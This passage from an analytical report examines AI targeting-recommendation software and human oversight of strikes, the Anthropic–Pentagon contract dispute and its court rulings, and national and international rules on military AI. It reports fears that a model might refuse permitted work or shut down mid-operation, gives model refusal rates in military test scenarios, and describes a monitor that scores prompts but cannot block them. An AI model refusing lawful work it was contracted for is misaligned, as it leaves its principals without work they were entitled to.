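The second is that people could supervise the agent while it works. She replies that it makes too many decisions too quickly for people to follow, so only another AI could keep up, and that AI would also have to interpret what it saw. The people overseeing the second AI would be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether a target was lawful.

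The third is that a human still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. If she charges this innocent man, the main explanation is what the officer left out, even though she signed the papers.

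The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a signature is enough. It is a weaker argument against agents in particular, because human analysts have always chosen what their commanders see. When an agent makes the selection, no person has made that choice, so there is no equivalent of the police officer to question or discipline. That is a serious problem for responsibility, but it doesn't show that the commander's own judgement is worthless.

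Davidovic also seems to raise her standard partway through. At first, she requires only that human judgement be part of the explanation, but in the prosecutor example she asks what the primary cause was. A commander who gets ten proposals from an agent, orders a fresh drone flight for each and rejects three has clearly affected who dies. Experiments are needed to find out whether commanders really do this, and the answer will differ between armies.

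Part of the problem also looks fixable. Davidovic says that even if programmers write a rule for when the agent must consult a person, a language model would have to interpret it. But ordinary software can block a proposal until it has two separate sources and a signature, without a language model interpreting the rule. She recommends such components later in the paper. They would prevent the agent from skipping a required step, but they wouldn't show that it had left out the alibi. To find that omission, reviewers would need the original material and enough time to search it themselves, at least for a sample of cases.

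Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic because armies are already adopting this technology. She proposes better testing, oversight built into the software, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. She also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, since it can be "window-dressing" that distracts from other safeguards. The ICRC, by contrast, makes the preservation of human judgement its guiding principle. The two views are compatible if armies accept that they must demonstrate human control for each system.

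### Outside war

The law of war lets armies kill enemy fighters because they belong to the enemy's forces, even if they are asleep. In peacetime, human-rights law generally lets a government use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life. Even certain proof that a man belongs to an armed group would not be enough to justify killing him. Police would have to arrest him if they could, and a court would have to hear his case.

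"Proportionality" also means something different in peacetime than in war. In war, a commander doesn't count the fighter's own life as part of the harm to be weighed against the military advantage, but in peacetime the life of the person targeted counts as well. An army therefore can't hand its police a model and a cut-off score that it considers lawful for a battlefield.

Much peacetime targeting leads to surveillance or arrest rather than a strike. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on these rights, forbids arbitrary arrest and arbitrary interference with privacy. A government that searches everybody's phone records for suspicious patterns intrudes on millions of people before it has reason to suspect any of them. Mali has ratified the treaty, but its Lakana 360 platform produces dossiers without a court order. China has signed the treaty but never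 ratified it.

The argument that AI assistance protects people by providing better information largely fails in cases of repression. In war, a more accurate model can protect civilians, because the army wants to attack fighters and hits civilians partly by mistake. When a government hunts dissidents, they are the intended targets, so a more accurate model makes them easier to catch, although it would also spare some people whom the police would have arrested by mistake.

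This is a reason to judge the users and their purpose as well as the software. It doesn't prove that armies should give up the technology, since a country under attack may need it and a repressive government can get similar models elsewhere. What happens to wartime databases after the fighting also matters, because a list of suspected militants would be useful to a secret police force.

The boundary between war and peace can be unclear. Human-rights law continues to apply during an armed conflict, although lawyers generally use the law of war to decide whether killing a fighter was arbitrary. In Mali, for example, the law of war allows the army to attack insurgents. But a journalist in Bamako who criticises the government is still a civilian, and the conflict gives the intelligence service no right to abduct him.

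## Who sets the limits on targeting assistance

The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it, but it doesn't specify which tasks military staff may give to a model. More specific limits come mostly from AI companies' contracts and armed forces' own orders. Hardly any of these limits restrict software that only recommends targets.

### What the companies allow

An AI company can enforce its rules on ordinary customers through refusals, monitoring and bans. When an army runs the model on classified networks, the company can't see what the soldiers ask, so it depends mainly on the contract.

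Google once tried to stay out of targeting. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against its work on Project Maven, arguing that the company should not be in the business of war. Google decided not to renew the contract, and the work continued under Palantir. Google also published principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. These promises were only company policy, so no customer or court could enforce them, and Google dropped both in February 2025. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and another executive argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with them to support national security. By the end of that year, Pentagon staff could use Google's Gemini model on GenAI.mil, their platform for commercial AI.

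OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications until January 2024. In February 2026, the company announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The terms it published allow all lawful purposes, but its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an internal memo in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, reportedly dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater."

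Google and xAI haven't published their military contracts in full. But on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so both companies have presumably accepted it. In February he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

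American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. By January 2026, those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

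Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

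Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces used Claude in it through Maven. The Pentagon was relying on a supplier it had just declared a danger to national security, though it could hardly have replaced the model in a day.

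### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the government should set the limits, because voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but have no such power over a company. Commanders also can't plan an operation reliably if a supplier may object halfway through. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. If his account is accurate, this arrangement would have been terrible for a base under attack by a drone swarm.

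The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic would add more limits. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military doesn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported.

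Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. This is an objection to present technology, since Amodei accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence. He objects to mass surveillance because the law is out of date. Agencies can lawfully obtain a lot of scattered data about Americans, and a model could easily turn it into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) also told the appeal court that existing law is inadequate to deal with this. If they are right, a promise to do only what is lawful offers Americans little protection from such surveillance.

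Anthropic denied wanting control over operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei stressed how widely the military already used Claude and accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon is right that a company shouldn't approve individual strikes. But a limit that both sides know before they sign is different from a veto in the middle of a battle, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. If it had no interest in either forbidden use, the limits should also have caused it little trouble. The likely problem was uncertainty about where they applied. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". A Ukrainian drone that flies its last few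 hundred metres by itself, for example, could count as autonomous under one definition but not another. Fortune also quoted Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's last draft contained "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will.

Anthropic's position is also weak in practice because the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its limits would have worked only if the Pentagon chose to respect them or someone inside reported a breach. An act of Congress would at least bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

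### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law Hegseth used in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the public announcements. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat in that memo, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

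Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a risk. This is weaker evidence than the email, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an army has the most reason to worry about unreliability in a supplier it can't do without.

The government's account of the danger changed too. On 17 March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of future updates, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down this designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

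The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September, in a case concerning a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. He also called it "deeply sobering" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make operations fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

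Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply updates. The majority therefore didn't need the claim about switching Claude off. The Pentagon tests every new Claude model before using it, which should reduce the risk. But its shortage of testers gives the majority's view some support, because the Pentagon has to trust Anthropic if it can't test the models properly.

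Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems better suited to AI models, because every leading company trains its models to refuse some things. In the tests of military scenarios described earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The tests used commercial versions, and the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute, but refusals alone can't explain why the Pentagon blacklisted only one supplier.

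For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. It can't also bar them from using Claude for other customers, as Hegseth first announced it would. Other federal agencies may still buy Claude. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had already retreated from that broader ban in the California case, saying that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

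On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that this ruling may not last.

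### What the two bans leave out

The two uses that Anthropic refused don't include recommending targets to a person who approves them. Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could have ranked 3,000 candidate targets in Iran and written the summary an officer read before approving each strike. Even if the officer had spent only 45 seconds on each target, this wouldn't have counted as autonomous warfare in the usual sense, because a person would have made the final decision.

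The surveillance ban also protects only Americans. It wouldn't have stopped an intelligence agency from using Claude to profile everyone in a foreign city. Anthropic's ordinary customers face a much stricter rule and may not use Claude to compile dossiers on activists or journalists in any country.

If the Pentagon had accepted both bans in full, it could therefore have used Claude in the Iran campaign much as it did. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular military operation. Michael claimed that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

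A contract could regulate recommendations by requiring the army to measure how often the model is wrong, record which targets it proposed, or give reviewers a minimum amount of time. These terms would address the failures suggested by the evidence on human review without giving the company a say in which targets to strike. Neither side seems to have proposed anything like this in the negotiations the California court described.

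### Rules that governments have made

State rules also tend to treat autonomous weapons as the main danger. The table compares the main rules by whom they bind and whether they cover decision-support software.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Software that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The U.S. Department of Defense | Not covered unless it is part of a weapon |
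| Executive Order 12333 | American intelligence agencies | Covered when it uses information about Americans |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and users in the EU | Exempt if its use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Legal reviews of new weapons under Additional Protocol I | States that joined the treaty | Disputed |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | Nobody | Covered in general terms |
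| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Nobody legally | Covered |
| Declarations from the REAIM summits | Nobody legally | Covered |

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every strike. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Defense One's report that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets must therefore refer to some other order or to normal practice.

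The directive also covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These can include software that finds possible targets and shows them to the operator. A drone with such software falls under the directive, but a planning platform like Maven doesn't, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Even if both could give an officer the same recommendation, only the drone's software would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and design.

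The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time, and people harmed by a breach can't normally sue over it. In 2020 the Pentagon also adopted ethical principles for all its AI, including decision support. One of them calls for "traceable" AI, but the principles set no minimum time for an officer to spend on a recommendation and no maximum error rate.

American intelligence agencies have firmer rules for information about Americans. Under Executive Order 12333, they may collect, keep and share it only under procedures the attorney general has approved. The procedures apply whether an analyst or a model does the work. But agencies can buy some kinds of data, such as phone locations, that they might need a warrant to demand, which was one of Anthropic's concerns. Foreigners abroad have much weaker protection. A president can change an executive order without Congress's approval, although Congress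 and the courts enforce separate limits on wiretapping.

### Europe and the international talks

The EU AI Act has the strongest penalties of these rules, but its exemption covers both armies and intelligence services, whether they build the software or buy it. The exemption depends on the system's use, so if a police force took over an army's program for identifying suspects, the Act would apply to the police.

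Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon or "means or method of warfare" would be lawful before they use it. Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. If it is, the treaty already requires the states that joined it to review such software in advance, but they don't have to publish the review.

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not opened formal negotiations by the start of that year. Such a treaty would probably not cover Maven or Lavender, because neither is an autonomous weapon.

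The General Assembly addressed military AI more broadly in December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/239 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks states and organisations for their views. The ICRC made its proposals on decision support, discussed earlier, in response. Such resolutions are not legally binding, so the large majority mainly shows that few governments object to the general principle.

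The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have gone into more detail but are losing support from the countries that matter most. The United States and China both endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China didn't endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

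The American-led Political Declaration of 2023 comes closest to addressing the problems with human review. The more than fifty states that have endorsed it promise to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But the declaration doesn't require them to test whether that training works, for example with planted false targets, or to disclose the results.
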